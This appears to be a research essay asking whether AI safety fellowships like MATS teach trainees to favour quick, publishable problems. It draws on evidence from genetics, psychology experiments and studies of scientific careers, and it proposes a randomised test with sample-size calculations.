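In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict the number of papers on a gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features, such as its length and how much RNA cells make from it. They trained the model on 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data and tested it on the other 10%. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. With just 15 of the features, the correlation was 0.61. Researchers had long suspected that these features affect how easily a gene can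 be studied with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other organisms, such as mice, raised the correlation to 0.87.

Easy genes may be good choices, and the well-studied ones were more important on average. They were three to five times as likely to show up in genetic studies of human traits or to be sensitive to damaging mutations. But the gap in attention between the most and least studied genes was larger, at 13-fold. The model predicted NIH spending on each gene with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links between genes and diseases. NIH spending seems to have been more closely related to ease and history than to medical importance.

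The study includes a real comparison close to that of Alice and Bob. Stoeger and colleagues sorted scientists who did not yet lead a laboratory as principal investigators by how much attention the genes in their papers had received. Those whose genes fell in the least-studied fifth were less likely to become principal investigators later, and much less likely according to The New York Times (2018). Luís Amaral, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that all the rewards favour genes that others have already studied thoroughly.

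This pattern fits a selection effect. If people who study neglected genes seldom get laboratories, they train fewer students, and the next generation learns on popular genes without anyone changing their mind. But the comparison can't show that the choice of gene caused the difference. Scientists who worked on obscure genes may have had weaker mentors or less money, and some may have left for better jobs. The difference was also concentrated among people who worked on the most neglected genes. Those who worked on genes in the middle fifth by popularity did nearly as well as those who worked on the most popular ones, so an unfashionable topic may not hurt a career unless almost nobody else studies it.

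Skill lock-in also explains part of the pattern. Thomas Stoeger told The New York Times that people who study well-known genes have a head start over those who must first make the tools to study other genes. But a lack of tools doesn't seem to explain all of it, because attention has stayed about equally unequal since 2000 even as technology improved. The sequencing of the human genome didn't change this, though it gave scientists a list of nearly all the genes they had been missing. About 27% of genes have never received the equivalent of a full paper, though for 83% of these, data already exist that could help someone plan an experiment. Even so, a scientist who wants to work on an obscure gene may have to make many of her own materials.

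The results on grants are harder to reconcile with the HHMI study, because offering money for exploration did not lead scientists to explore less familiar genes. NIH has grants for exploratory research, which don't require preliminary data, as well as grants for innovative research and for training. Stoeger and colleagues found that papers from all these grants were about as concentrated on a small set of genes as the rest of the literature, in which 5% of genes account for half of the publications.

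The two findings can both be right. Exploratory grants relax one requirement for one project, but the scientist will soon need another grant and perhaps a job, and reviewers will probably judge her by the same criteria as before. HHMI removed much of that pressure for years. For alignment, this suggests that labeling some fellowship projects "ambitious" may reveal little about fellows' real preferences, because they will still be looking for work in three months. Stoeger and colleagues call for stable, long-term support for people who study the unknown.

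Scientists may also avoid neglected genes even when those genes would be easy to pursue. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a later study, examined experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. Neglected genes often appear among the significant results, but researchers leave them out when they summarise the results and write the paper, and later studies don't bring them back. The reason may be legibility, if well-known genes are easier to explain to readers because there is existing work to connect them to. But papers on neglected genes may attract more citations, so researchers who leave them out may be misjudging the rewards or following a preference that the rewards don't justify.

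The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether a sudden new problem would change what researchers chose to study. Genome-wide experiments soon identified human genes that were likely to matter in the disease. According to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, researchers were ignoring those genes unless they had already received more attention than others before the pandemic. Selection can hardly explain this, because there was no time for people who preferred neglected genes to leave. Existing tools and skills explain it well, since scientists in a hurry use what they have, but a habit might explain it too. The study was early and couldn't establish whether a paper that mentioned a gene was really investigating its role in the disease.

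Stoeger and colleagues list training, along with grants, tools and career prospects, among the things that might keep a field on its old topics. They found that training grants support work on the same popular genes as other grants. This corresponds to the first link in the claim about alignment, that organisers and mentors choose projects on which students can get results. The finding doesn't show that the training makes students keep preferring popular genes. To test that, someone would have to follow students after they leave their mentors and compare the topics the students choose with what their mentors were working on.

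## Checking whether preferences formed in training last

Nobody has published a study that records what alignment trainees want to work on and asks them again years later. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments and studies of scientists' careers. In the experiments, psychologists paid people for effort and watched which tasks they chose once the pay stopped. They assigned the pay at random, so they can tell what caused the choices, but they watched for only one session. The career studies cover decades and very large numbers of scientists, but nobody assigned those scientists to mentors or topics at random, so it is much harder to establish why they made their choices.

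### Paying people for effort and then letting them choose

A fellowship can leave a habit only if its rewards change what people choose after the rewards end. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) tested whether this can happen in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*. In a memory task, 121 students at a German university saw letters one at a time and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one that had come one, two or three places earlier. Looking three places back is much harder than looking one back. The task took about 15 minutes, split into 15 blocks, and students earned between 1 and 60 cents after each block.

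For 63 of the students, pay depended on effort. They earned 1 to 5 cents for a block of the easiest version and 40 to 60 cents for a block of the hardest. Within each range, the payment depended on how forcefully the student's heart was contracting, which rises with mental effort. The other 58 earned random amounts. Nobody learned the rule behind the payments. Accuracy hardly mattered, because students needed only half of their answers to be right, which they managed on almost every block.

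Every student then did a series of maths problems and chose how hard they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experimenters had told them that they would earn no more money and would not hear how well they did. Students whose pay had depended on effort chose an average level of 3.10, and the others chose 2.87, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. This is thin evidence on its own, because the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only after adjusting for how good the students thought they were at maths.

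Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment online with five groups totalling 1,457 people, this time paying only for the difficulty of each block. Two of the five groups showed a significant effect, and one showed almost none. Pooled, the effect was 0.22 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.33. This means that a randomly chosen person who was paid for effort would prefer harder maths than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean that the pay had made no difference. The team says that these are all the studies it ran with the online version, and it registered four of the five in advance, so unreported failures are unlikely. In 2024, Westbrook, Inzlicht and two co-authors similarly reported that adults rewarded for effort on a task went on choosing its more challenging levels after the rewards had stopped.

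The difference in preference between the groups lasted through the whole maths task, and online it tended to widen towards the end. But the task came straight after the training, and the experiment ended there. Clay and colleagues think it unlikely that so little training could form a habit, though they can't rule out a short-lived preference for the kind of task that had just paid well. In the laboratory, the students paid for effort also described themselves as slightly keener on challenges, but this result did not appear online. The team suspects that a stable change in motivation would take much longer training.

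### Why the experiments only partly fit the claim

These experiments show that people can learn to choose harder tasks, whereas critics of training programmes think fellows learn to avoid them. Clay and colleagues suggest how that could happen. Schools and employers mostly reward success, and people fail more often at hard tasks, so they may learn to treat the need for effort as a sign that they will probably fail. A fellowship that rewards presentable results could teach the same lesson about problems such as ELK.

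The team didn't test this suggestion, because its comparison group received random pay and no group received pay for choosing easy tasks. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) describes older experiments that come closer. Rats and children rewarded for a hard task later worked harder and persisted longer than those rewarded for an easy one, an effect psychologists call learned industriousness. But comparing those two groups doesn't show whether the hard task raised the willingness to work or the easy task lowered it. Only a drop after the easy task would support the critics, and detecting one would require a third group with neither kind of training.

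If the effect does run in reverse and is as large as the pooled online figure of 0.22 standard deviations, the programme would reduce the share of fellows choosing a hard problem from an assumed 20% to about 14%. In a group of 120, the size of the summer 2026 MATS cohort, about seven fewer people would choose one. That is a small change for the cohort, but agent foundations had only eight FTEs in the 2025 headcount, so seven people a year would matter a great deal there. This assumes that the shift lasts for months, which nobody has tested.

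Willingness to work hard is also different from willingness to take risks. A student who picks a hard maths problem in the laboratory has to work harder but loses very little if she gets it wrong. Someone who chooses ELK over probes gives up a likely small success for an unlikely large one, and people who enjoy effort may still refuse to do that. The junior researchers who complained of "paper grinding" were working very hard on problems they had chosen for being publishable, so a programme could teach both industriousness and streetlighting.

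Outside rewards such as pay can also reduce people's interest in the rewarded activity. Clay and colleagues cite a large body of research that found this, which is why they measured later choices on a different task. If the same happens in fellowships, someone who spends three months earning approval for work on probes might be less interested in probes afterwards. The laboratory evidence therefore gives no firm prediction even of whether training would increase or reduce interest in the methods it rewards.

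### Keeping a topic and keeping a taste

Researchers who study careers work mostly from publication records, which show what people worked on much better than what they prefer to work on. Suppose 100 fellows all spend their fellowships training probes to detect lies. Two years later, they might be doing the following (the numbers are invented).

| | Quick projects | A hard problem |
|---|---|---|
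| Same topic | 40 still train probes | 10 have taken up ELK |
| New topic | 40 attack models to find faults | 10 have moved to agent foundations |

Half of the fellows have kept their topic, but 80 of them still do quick projects. A study that measured only topics would count the 40 who now attack models as unaffected by the fellowship, although they may be the clearest cases of a streetlight habit. It would also count the ten on ELK as stuck, although they have done what the critics want. Tan gave up sparse autoencoders within months of training on them and moved to experiments that often give faster results, which shows that a researcher can change topic and still favor quick work.

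The career studies are still useful because they show how long the effects of training generally last. They also show that scientists have many reasons to stay near their first topic that are unrelated to a preference for easy problems.

### How far scientists drift from their mentors

In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how scientists move away from their mentors' topics. They studied more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, using papers from 1960 to 2021. For each pair, they built a network of both people's papers, linking two papers whenever a later paper cited both. Papers on related subjects form clusters in such a network, and they treated each cluster of at least ten papers as a topic.

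They then sorted each mentee's topics by how much the mentor had worked on them. On a *primary* topic, the mentor had published more than on his median topic. On a *secondary* topic, he had published at least once but no more than on his median topic, and on a *new* topic he had published nothing. In the first ten years of their careers, mentees earned about as much citation credit on their mentor's primary topics as on his secondary ones. Somewhere between years 10 and 20, they began to earn clearly more on secondary topics. They earned the least on new topics at the start, and only after about 20 years did they earn more on new topics than on primary ones.

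Scientists do leave the topics they trained on, but many take a decade or more, and they often move first to their mentor's secondary topics. Skill lock-in predicts roughly this order. A chemist can take up her mentor's side project with the tools she already has, and the project gives her new tools that make the next move easier. A lasting taste for quick results is compatible with the same path, but it gives no reason to expect the stop at the mentor's secondary topics.

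The paradox in the title concerns citations. Mentees who worked at a moderate distance from their mentors' topics received more citations than those who stayed closest or moved furthest. The pattern appeared in all three sciences, and when Xing and colleagues measured distance by the wording of papers. Their full statistical model, which included topic distance, output and the mentor's own citations, explained only 16% to 20% of the differences in mentees' citations. The sample also favours survivors, because each scientist had at least 20 papers and the analysis of distance covered only careers of 30 years or more. It would therefore leave out someone who moved away from their mentor's topics early, had no success and left science.

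A scientist's breadth is more like a taste than her choice of topic is, because she can carry it from one subject to the next. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured breadth by counting how many fields a scientist had entered by the time she had published *N* papers. They found that this count grows roughly in proportion to *N*^β, where β differs from person to person. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, so his number of fields grew by about 65% each time his number of papers doubled. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23, which gives an increase of about 17%.

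The team compared 87,840 scientists with their main advisors and found that students tend to resemble their advisors in β. The resemblance was slightly weaker for an advisor's later students and for students much younger than their advisor. Lin and colleagues infer that advisors pass on a way of doing research to their students. They also found that the reference a scientist cites most often usually dates from early in her career, which they attribute to the lasting influence of training. This was less true of generalists, who have a high β.

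If the claim about advisors is right, it supports a lasting taste more than any other career finding, because β is measured over a scientist's whole career and across subjects. But students and advisors choose each other, often because they like to work the same way. They have usually trained in the same discipline too, and generalists have become rarer over the past century in all ten disciplines examined, fastest in the natural sciences. An advisor and a student who entered physics 20 years apart would probably be more alike than two scientists picked at random, even if the advisor had taught the student nothing.

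β also says nothing about difficulty. A theorist who spends 30 years on ELK would have a low β. A researcher who trains probes one year, attacks models the next and builds benchmarks in the third would have a higher one, provided the classification counts these as separate fields, and she might never have touched a hard problem. In the critics' terms she is the one to worry about, although she would look like the more adventurous of the two.

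The results on output are more relevant to streetlighting. Throughout their careers, the most specialised quarter of scientists published considerably more papers a year than the most wide-ranging quarter. The wide-ranging scientists were more likely to write highly disruptive papers, which later authors cite without also citing the earlier work behind them. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to write one as specialists were at the start of theirs. Specialising, the style that produces more papers, has become more common. Scientists may have learned it from their advisors, but employers who count papers would have caused the same trend by hiring specialists.

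### Why staying put can be the sensible choice

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by shared references. The probability of switching topics from one paper to the next was low early in a career, peaked around the twentieth year and then declined. For half of the physicists, three topics accounted for more than 70% of their papers.

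A fellow who is still working on probes three years after her fellowship is therefore doing what young physicists usually do, so her choice shouldn't need a special explanation. The peak at year 20 also counts against the idea that early training permanently fixes what scientists work on, at least in terms of topic.

Early switching also went with lower output. The most productive tenth of the physicists switched topics less than average during their first 12 years and more than average afterwards. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. These are correlations, and some people presumably switched early because their first topic was going badly. Even so, a young scientist who needs papers to get her next job would have an incentive to stay on her topic, and more freedom to move later. A better-established scientist may also have the skills and collaborators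 to work on several topics at once.

Zeng and colleagues also built a simple simulation that reproduces much of the pattern. In it, a scientist moves through a network of papers, where each new paper is a neighbour of an old one. She usually returns to one of her earlier papers and continues from there, and occasionally she jumps a step further away. When she returns with a probability of about 60%, she works on about 1.8 topics a year, which matches the real physicists. The simulation leaves out training, rewards and difficulty. It can't show why real scientists behave this way, but it shows that a scientist who usually starts her next project near an old one will keep a few topics for years, whatever her tastes.

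Papers that depart sharply from an author's earlier work usually receive fewer citations, which Hill and colleagues, in Nature in 2025, called the pivot penalty. Xing and colleagues think this penalty and the loss of contact with the mentor's network and resources are probably part of why mentees who moved furthest from their mentors' work did worse over their careers.

The penalty affects whether a researcher's choice counts as streetlighting. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of success gave the hard problem a score of 5, against 3 for the easy one. Suppose that 5% applies to someone who trained on hard problems, and that a fellow who trained on probes has half that chance. Her score for the hard problem is then 2.5, which is lower than the easy problem's 3. She is right to stay with probes, and an observer who used the 5% figure would wrongly accuse her of streetlighting.

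A researcher who moves from probes to a new area may get fewer citations because she is less competent there, or because readers don't know her and overlook work that is just as good. Only a lack of competence lowers her chance of solving the problem. Neglect by readers lowers her reward but not the value of her work, so it would push her back towards probes by changing her incentives. Citation counts alone can't separate the two explanations.

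### Who kept old topics when deep learning took over

The closest parallel to alignment comes from machine learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did far better than its rivals on a standard image-recognition test. Within a few years deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had displaced much of the statistical work that had dominated the field. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading conferences, in the decade before AlexNet, following their papers there until 2022.

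For each year, a researcher's new papers got a score from 0 to 100 for how similar they were to her earlier ones. A language model turned titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and papers with similar lists got a high score. The average score was 41. The measure picks up changes in method as well as subject, so a researcher who applied deep learning to a problem she was already studying would count as having moved.

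Researchers stayed closest to their old work after their most productive years. For each extra paper in the previous year, their score for closeness to earlier work rose by about 3.2 points, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Citations mattered much less, as a rise of ten places on a 100-place citation ranking went with a rise of only 0.15 points. These figures compare different years in the same person's career, so they can't be explained just by some people being both prolific and reluctant to change topics. Some of the link may come from follow-up papers, since a year with many papers leaves many questions to follow up.

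People who had found a way of working that brought what Bao and colleagues call "visible and immediate signals" grew more reluctant to give it up, which resembles what critics of short training projects describe. After 2013, a score for staying put that was ten points higher went with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank about 1.8 places lower. Before 2013, there was no clear link between staying put and citations.

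The loss was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 but reached about 2.8 places for every ten points by 2022. A researcher who watched her own citations would have had almost no warning for three years, while her paper count still looked healthy. Alignment researchers who rely on similar feedback may learn equally late that automated researchers have made their kind of project less valuable.

The evidence that researchers who stay close to their old work publish more papers is stronger than the evidence that they are cited less. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had looked alike before 2013. On average, the one who stayed closer to her old work published about 0.84 more papers a year. Her citation rank was about one place lower, which could easily be chance. In the main analysis, the declining popularity of older topics accounted for about a fifth of the citation penalty.

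A habit formed by early success could have kept these researchers from moving to deep learning. They may also have lacked the skills, or have preferred a reliable flow of papers to a chance at more influential work. Bao and colleagues can't tell whether researchers stayed because moving was difficult or because they chose more papers over more citations. They add that the people who moved furthest may have been those whose skills transferred best, in which case not everyone could have matched their success. Reluctance to move may have been rational, because prolific researchers had the most output to lose.

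Selection also changed the group, as the number of its researchers who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Researchers whose output before 2013 was one standard deviation higher had less than half the odds of leaving. Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob would predict this, since Bob has results to show and Alice has none. But whether a researcher had stuck to her topics before 2013 made no clear difference to whether she left, so selection does not appear to have specifically favoured people who disliked change.

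It is also unclear which group was streetlighting. The researchers who kept their old methods continued to publish work that others valued less and less, which is partly streetlighting and partly perseveration. Those who switched may also have been streetlighting, since they moved to an area where results were coming quickly and many others were already working. Citations measure what other researchers found useful, so if most of a field is looking in the wrong place, a paper could be highly cited for helping them continue.

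### From minutes or years to three months

A fellowship is very different from what either kind of evidence covers. A full-time fellow works roughly 480 hours in 12 weeks, nearly 2,000 times as long as the training in the memory experiment. The extra time makes a lasting change more plausible than the experiment alone does, but the experiment can't show how the effect grows with time or how quickly it fades. A person could get used to a reward within the first hour and change no further, or could need months before any change lasts.

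A doctoral student often spends five years with one advisor, while a fellow gets far less of her mentor's time. If an advisor's influence grew in proportion to the length of training, a three-month fellowship would have 5% of the effect of a five-year doctorate, or 25% with a 12-month extension. Even if students resembled their advisors entirely because of teaching, which is unlikely, a single fellowship would produce only a small resemblance.

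The fellowship may matter more than its length suggests. It may be a newcomer's first experience of research, when she has the least to compare it with. It also affects who hires her next, and that employer will shape her choices for years. The fellowship's influence would therefore last, but it would come at least as much from skills and incentives as from taste.

Many MATS applicants, however, already have a master's or doctoral background. If training does form tastes, these applicants formed much of theirs before they applied, in laboratories where someone else chose the projects. An organiser who saw their preference for quick results at the end of the fellowship could easily attribute it to MATS by mistake.

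How long an effect must last to count as lasting also depends on the field. In the physics and chemistry data, scientists still drew much of their credit from their mentors' main topics after ten years and moved on later. That is a long but temporary stage in a 40-year career. Suppose the pull of an alignment fellow's first project halves every three years. Nearly a third of it would remain after five years. For anyone who expects very capable AI within that time, the pull would last through most of the period in which the fellow's choice of problem could make a difference.

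## Testing for the habit in a training programme

No programme appears to have published a test of whether its training changes which problems people want to work on. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked the published results of 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs and Anthropic's fellowship, and found no comparison of participants with rejected applicants or any other group of similar people. Unpublished work may exist, since Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times.

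A programme could test for the habit by asking trainees to choose between research proposals before training. It would then give some of them a quick project and others an open-ended one, and later ask them all to choose again.

### Proposals that both sides have judged

The programme needs a fixed set of paired proposals. Each pair contains one problem that would yield something presentable within weeks and a harder one that might yield nothing for a year. Researchers disagree about which harder problems are worth the risk, so the judges should come from both sides, for instance four theorists who share Wentworth's or Soares's views and four leaders of empirical teams.

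The questions need care too. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety research for importance and tractability. An area counted as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The researchers acknowledge that this definition puts slow research at a disadvantage. The word "measurable" also mixes how likely progress is with how easy it is to see. The experts rated eliciting latent knowledge as highly important but not tractable. The researchers then multiplied the two ratings, each from 1 to 5, so importance could raise an area's score at most fivefold, whereas the hard problem in the earlier worked example was worth 20 times as much as the easy one.

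The programme's judges could instead estimate three numbers for each proposal: the value of a solution relative to a reference proposal, the chance that two capable newcomers would find one within two years, and the number of weeks before they would have something to show an outsider. In each pair, the proposal with the higher product of value and chance is worth more, and the one with fewer weeks is quicker.

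The judges will often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 AI-written proposals for four-month projects. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After they had discussed the proposals in pairs, they agreed on 68% of the judgments they held with strong confidence. Agreement reached about 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals that the first judge had scored at least two points apart. Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave caused 23% of the disagreements, and different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty caused 21%. Much the same disputes divide Wentworth from his critics. All ten judges came from MATS or one research centre, so a panel that included Wentworth's allies would probably agree less.

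An organiser should therefore start with far more proposals than she needs. The researchers in Baig's study spent about ten minutes on each one, including discussion, so 60 proposals would take each judge about ten hours. She might keep nine pairs in which both camps think the harder problem is worth more, and nine in which both think the quick one is. This leaves out the most disputed problems, so she should separately analyse the pairs on which the camps disagree. If trainees move away from hard problems that only the theorists think are worth more, this is streetlighting only if the theorists are right.

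### The first ranking

MATS already asks applicants to rank AI risks and scores the answers against a reference ordering. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of these scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. People who know that a ranking may affect their chances will try to give the answer that mentors want. The organiser should therefore ask for the ranking after offers have gone out and promise that no mentor will see the answers. She should also supervise the session to prevent misuse of AI tools. Of the 393 people in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, who had to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, MATS flagged 24 for such misuse.

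For each pair of problems, the interviewer asks which one the trainee would work on if she had two years' salary and no need to publish, and which one she would fund a stranger with the right skills to work on. A trainee who would fund a stranger to work on ELK but wouldn't work on it herself may lack the skills for it, which would be skill lock-in rather than a habit.

### Assigning projects by coin toss

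Once mentors have picked their trainees, the organiser asks who would accept either kind of project, a quick one or a hard problem with no promise of a result. Where a mentor has two willing trainees, a coin toss decides which of them gets the quick project, and the other starts on a hard problem. Both get the same pay, computing and hours with the mentor.

When a commenter on Thomas-Walters's post suggested that MATS randomise admission, Kidd objected that time is short, that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Randomising projects instead would still let mentors choose their fellows, though some mentors can't supervise both kinds of project, and it wouldn't shorten the wait for results.

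The two groups also need to be treated the same way after their projects end. At the end of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that over 60% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle. A trainee who has spent three months on an open-ended problem will usually have less to show. If the people who award extensions prefer papers, fewer trainees from the open-ended group will get one, and a difference between the groups two years later could come from funding or departures rather than a habit. The organiser can prevent much of this by guaranteeing, before the projects start, that both groups will have the same chance of an extension.

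A gap between the groups could also mean that open-ended projects make people bolder, not that quick ones make them cautious. Comparing each group's later answers with its first ranking helps to distinguish the two explanations. Applicants on the waiting list could show how preferences change without the programme, and there are about 63 of them for the summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026).

### Asking again, with money at stake

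In the last week, the organiser repeats the ranking with new proposals, rated by the judges in the same way, so that nobody answers from memory. She has to wait longer to find out whether a change lasts. MATS followed up one group of scholars about five months after the programme, which is too soon for this purpose. Most fellows go on to an extension, and many would still be in training a year after they started, so a follow-up two years after the start is safer.

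People may name a hard problem in a survey and still choose a quick one when their own time is at stake. To make the answers matter, the organiser can announce at the start that she will pick ten participants at random after the final ranking. Each will get two years' pay to work on the proposal they preferred in a randomly chosen pair, with no papers or reports due. At MATS's current rate of $6,400 a month, this would cost about $1.5 million. The MATS Residency wouldn't work for this because its staff continually assess projects on their progress, as MATS's *How it works* explains. Even two free years don't remove incentives completely, since the winners will need jobs afterwards.

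The organiser should also record what everyone actually works on and how that work is funded. A difference that appears in the rankings but not in the work of people with unrestricted funding would be weak evidence of a habit.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose 50% of trainees would choose the harder problem after an open-ended project, but only 30% after a quick one. The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Each group then needs

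*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.3 and *p̄* is their average, 0.4. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and set the false-alarm rate and the power. The two terms in the square brackets are about 1.358 and 0.570. Their sum squared is 3.72, and dividing by 0.04 gives 93. Both groups together need 186 people, which is more than one MATS cohort of 120 even if everyone agrees to take part.

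Some people won't answer two years later. If 20% drop out, each group has to start with 117 people to end with 93. Dropout could be much worse, since only 46% of alumni replied to the MATS survey that Thomas-Walters examined.

Trainees who share a mentor will tend to give similar answers, so four of them provide less information than four unrelated people. If each mentor supervises only one kind of project, the required number of trainees is therefore multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trainees per mentor and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between mentors' groups. With four trainees per mentor and a *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.3. Randomising within each mentor's group avoids most of this increase, but trainees who share a mentor will talk to each other, which may shrink the difference between those given different kinds of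 project.

| Assumptions | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 50% to 30%, everyone answers | 93 | 186 |
| 20% drop out | 117 | 234 |
| 20% drop out, four trainees per mentor | 152 | 304 |
| 54% drop out, four trainees per mentor | 263 | 526 |
| Fall from 20% to 14%, everyone answers | 615 | 1,230 |

If half of each cohort agreed to take part, recruiting 304 people would take about five cohorts. With three cohorts a year, the last answers would arrive more than three years after the first trainee started. Pooling several programmes would be faster. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026.

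The bottom row of the table uses the small shift that experiments on paying people for effort would suggest. A test with 93 people per group would probably miss a shift that small. If such a test found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 percentage points either side of zero, so the result would be evidence against a large habit but not a small one.

Adjusting for people's first rankings can reduce the number needed per group. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls by about a quarter, from 93 to 70. Careless answers increase it. If trainees chose between just one pair of proposals and 15% picked the one they didn't really prefer, true shares of 50% and 30% would look like 50% and 36%, and each group would need 196 people instead of 93. Such noise is likely, since the two halves of the research-taste test in MATS's *Work test score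 distributions & sub-score relationships* had a correlation of only 0.64. Counting a trainee as choosing harder problems when she picks them in at least five of nine pairs reduces the error to under 1%, provided her mistakes are independent.

### Better judgment that looks like a habit

A trainee may be right to rank a hard problem lower if she learns during the programme that it is less promising than she thought. The nine pairs in which the quick problem is the more valuable one help to distinguish this kind of change from a habit.

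| What the programme changed | Pairs where the harder problem is worth more | Pairs where the quick problem is worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for quick results | More quick choices | More quick choices |
| Ability to tell good problems from bad | Fewer quick choices | More quick choices |
| Belief in the odds on hard problems, now lower | More quick choices | More quick choices |

A change in taste and a change in belief produce the same choices, so the organiser also needs the trainees' own estimates. On a different day, the organiser shows them the proposals one at a time in random order and asks them to estimate each one's value and chance of success. If a trainee's estimates favour the hard problem but she still picks the quick one, that is consistent with a habit. If her choices follow her estimates but she now gives lower odds of success, her beliefs have changed. If her odds are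 lower than both camps of judges gave, the programme may have made her too pessimistic. The judges could also be wrong, because she has just spent three months finding out how hard such problems are.

People can adjust their estimates to fit their preferences, as Wentworth thinks Carol would. Asking about the two on separate days makes this harder, but it won't stop someone who has already convinced herself that ELK is hopeless.

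Trainees may also guess the purpose of the test. Anyone who has read Wentworth's post will recognise what a choice between probes and ELK is testing, and may pick ELK to look serious. The organiser can truthfully describe the study as one about how research interests change, mix in pairs that differ in topic but not in difficulty, and explain the rest at the end. Commenters on Thomas-Walters's post recommended publishing the outcomes to be measured and the analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and having people classify the outcomes without knowing who took part in the programme. Here, the classifiers shouldn't know which kind of project each trainee had.

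### Cheaper designs and their biases

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, to see how many work full-time on AI safety after eighteen months. To test for the streetlight habit, a programme could instead compare which problems the two groups choose. The groups should be similar because selection is imprecise. MATS found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

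MATS has no single cut-off, however, because each stream ranks its own applicants. An organiser would have to compare the last people each stream admitted with the first it turned down, and pool the results. This usually needs at least two or three times as many people as a randomised trial. Some of those turned down will join other fellowships. If 30% do, the measured difference shrinks by 30% and the number of people needed roughly doubles again.

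This design also compares training with no training, not one kind of project with another, so it answers a different question. Its results apply only to applicants near the admission bar. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, said that its courses exist mainly for the best three of about fifteen participants. When another commenter suggested that a few outstanding people might account for much of a programme's impact, Thomas-Walters answered that those people are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

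*Alumni grouped by their first project.* The organiser could classify each alumnus's first project as quick or open-ended and then look at the first project each chose independently. This needs only public papers, but people who like fast experiments apply to streams that run them, so a difference would appear even if training had no effect. She can reduce this bias at programmes such as LASR Labs, where participants rank the projects on offer, by comparing people who submitted the same ranking but got different projects. They had similar tastes at the start, and often got different projects only because places were limited. Economists compare schools in the same way when a lottery decides between children who applied to the same ones. But LASR takes only 12 to 16 people at a time, so finding enough matches would take years.

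Larger programmes have enough participants to test for the habit. A participant in the discussion *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* proposed following the alumni of several programmes over time, and said one SPAR batch had about 300 people. SPAR is remote and allows part-time work, so its graduates may differ from MATS's for many reasons besides their projects.

Judges from both camps could rate the grant proposals that alumni write a few years later, with names and programmes removed. These proposals show what alumni tried to work on. But applicants write proposals to please funders, so quick projects may reflect incentives rather than habit. The method also misses alumni who have left research.

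The judges will agree more if they answer narrow questions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, scored published papers against explicit standards, such as whether anyone had independently verified the claims. A second scorer gave the same mark in 83% of 24 cases, but those cases covered only three papers, and the standards concern things a reader can look up. Still, asking whether a proposal keeps the difficulty of the original problem should work better than asking how good it is.

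None of these less demanding designs measures what alumni preferred before they arrived, and nobody can collect that information afterwards. A programme that isn't ready for a trial can still have its next cohort complete the first ranking. This would take the judges' time and a supervised hour or two, and would make any later comparison much easier to interpret.

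## Choosing training problems that do not leave the habit

A full test of the habit would take more than three years, and a programme director must approve her next cohort's projects long before that. She can draw on advice from experienced scientists and on the records of a few small programmes that tried to do without quick results. Neither shows which projects leave a habit, so she should prefer changes that do little harm if the habit turns out not to exist.

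### The first project

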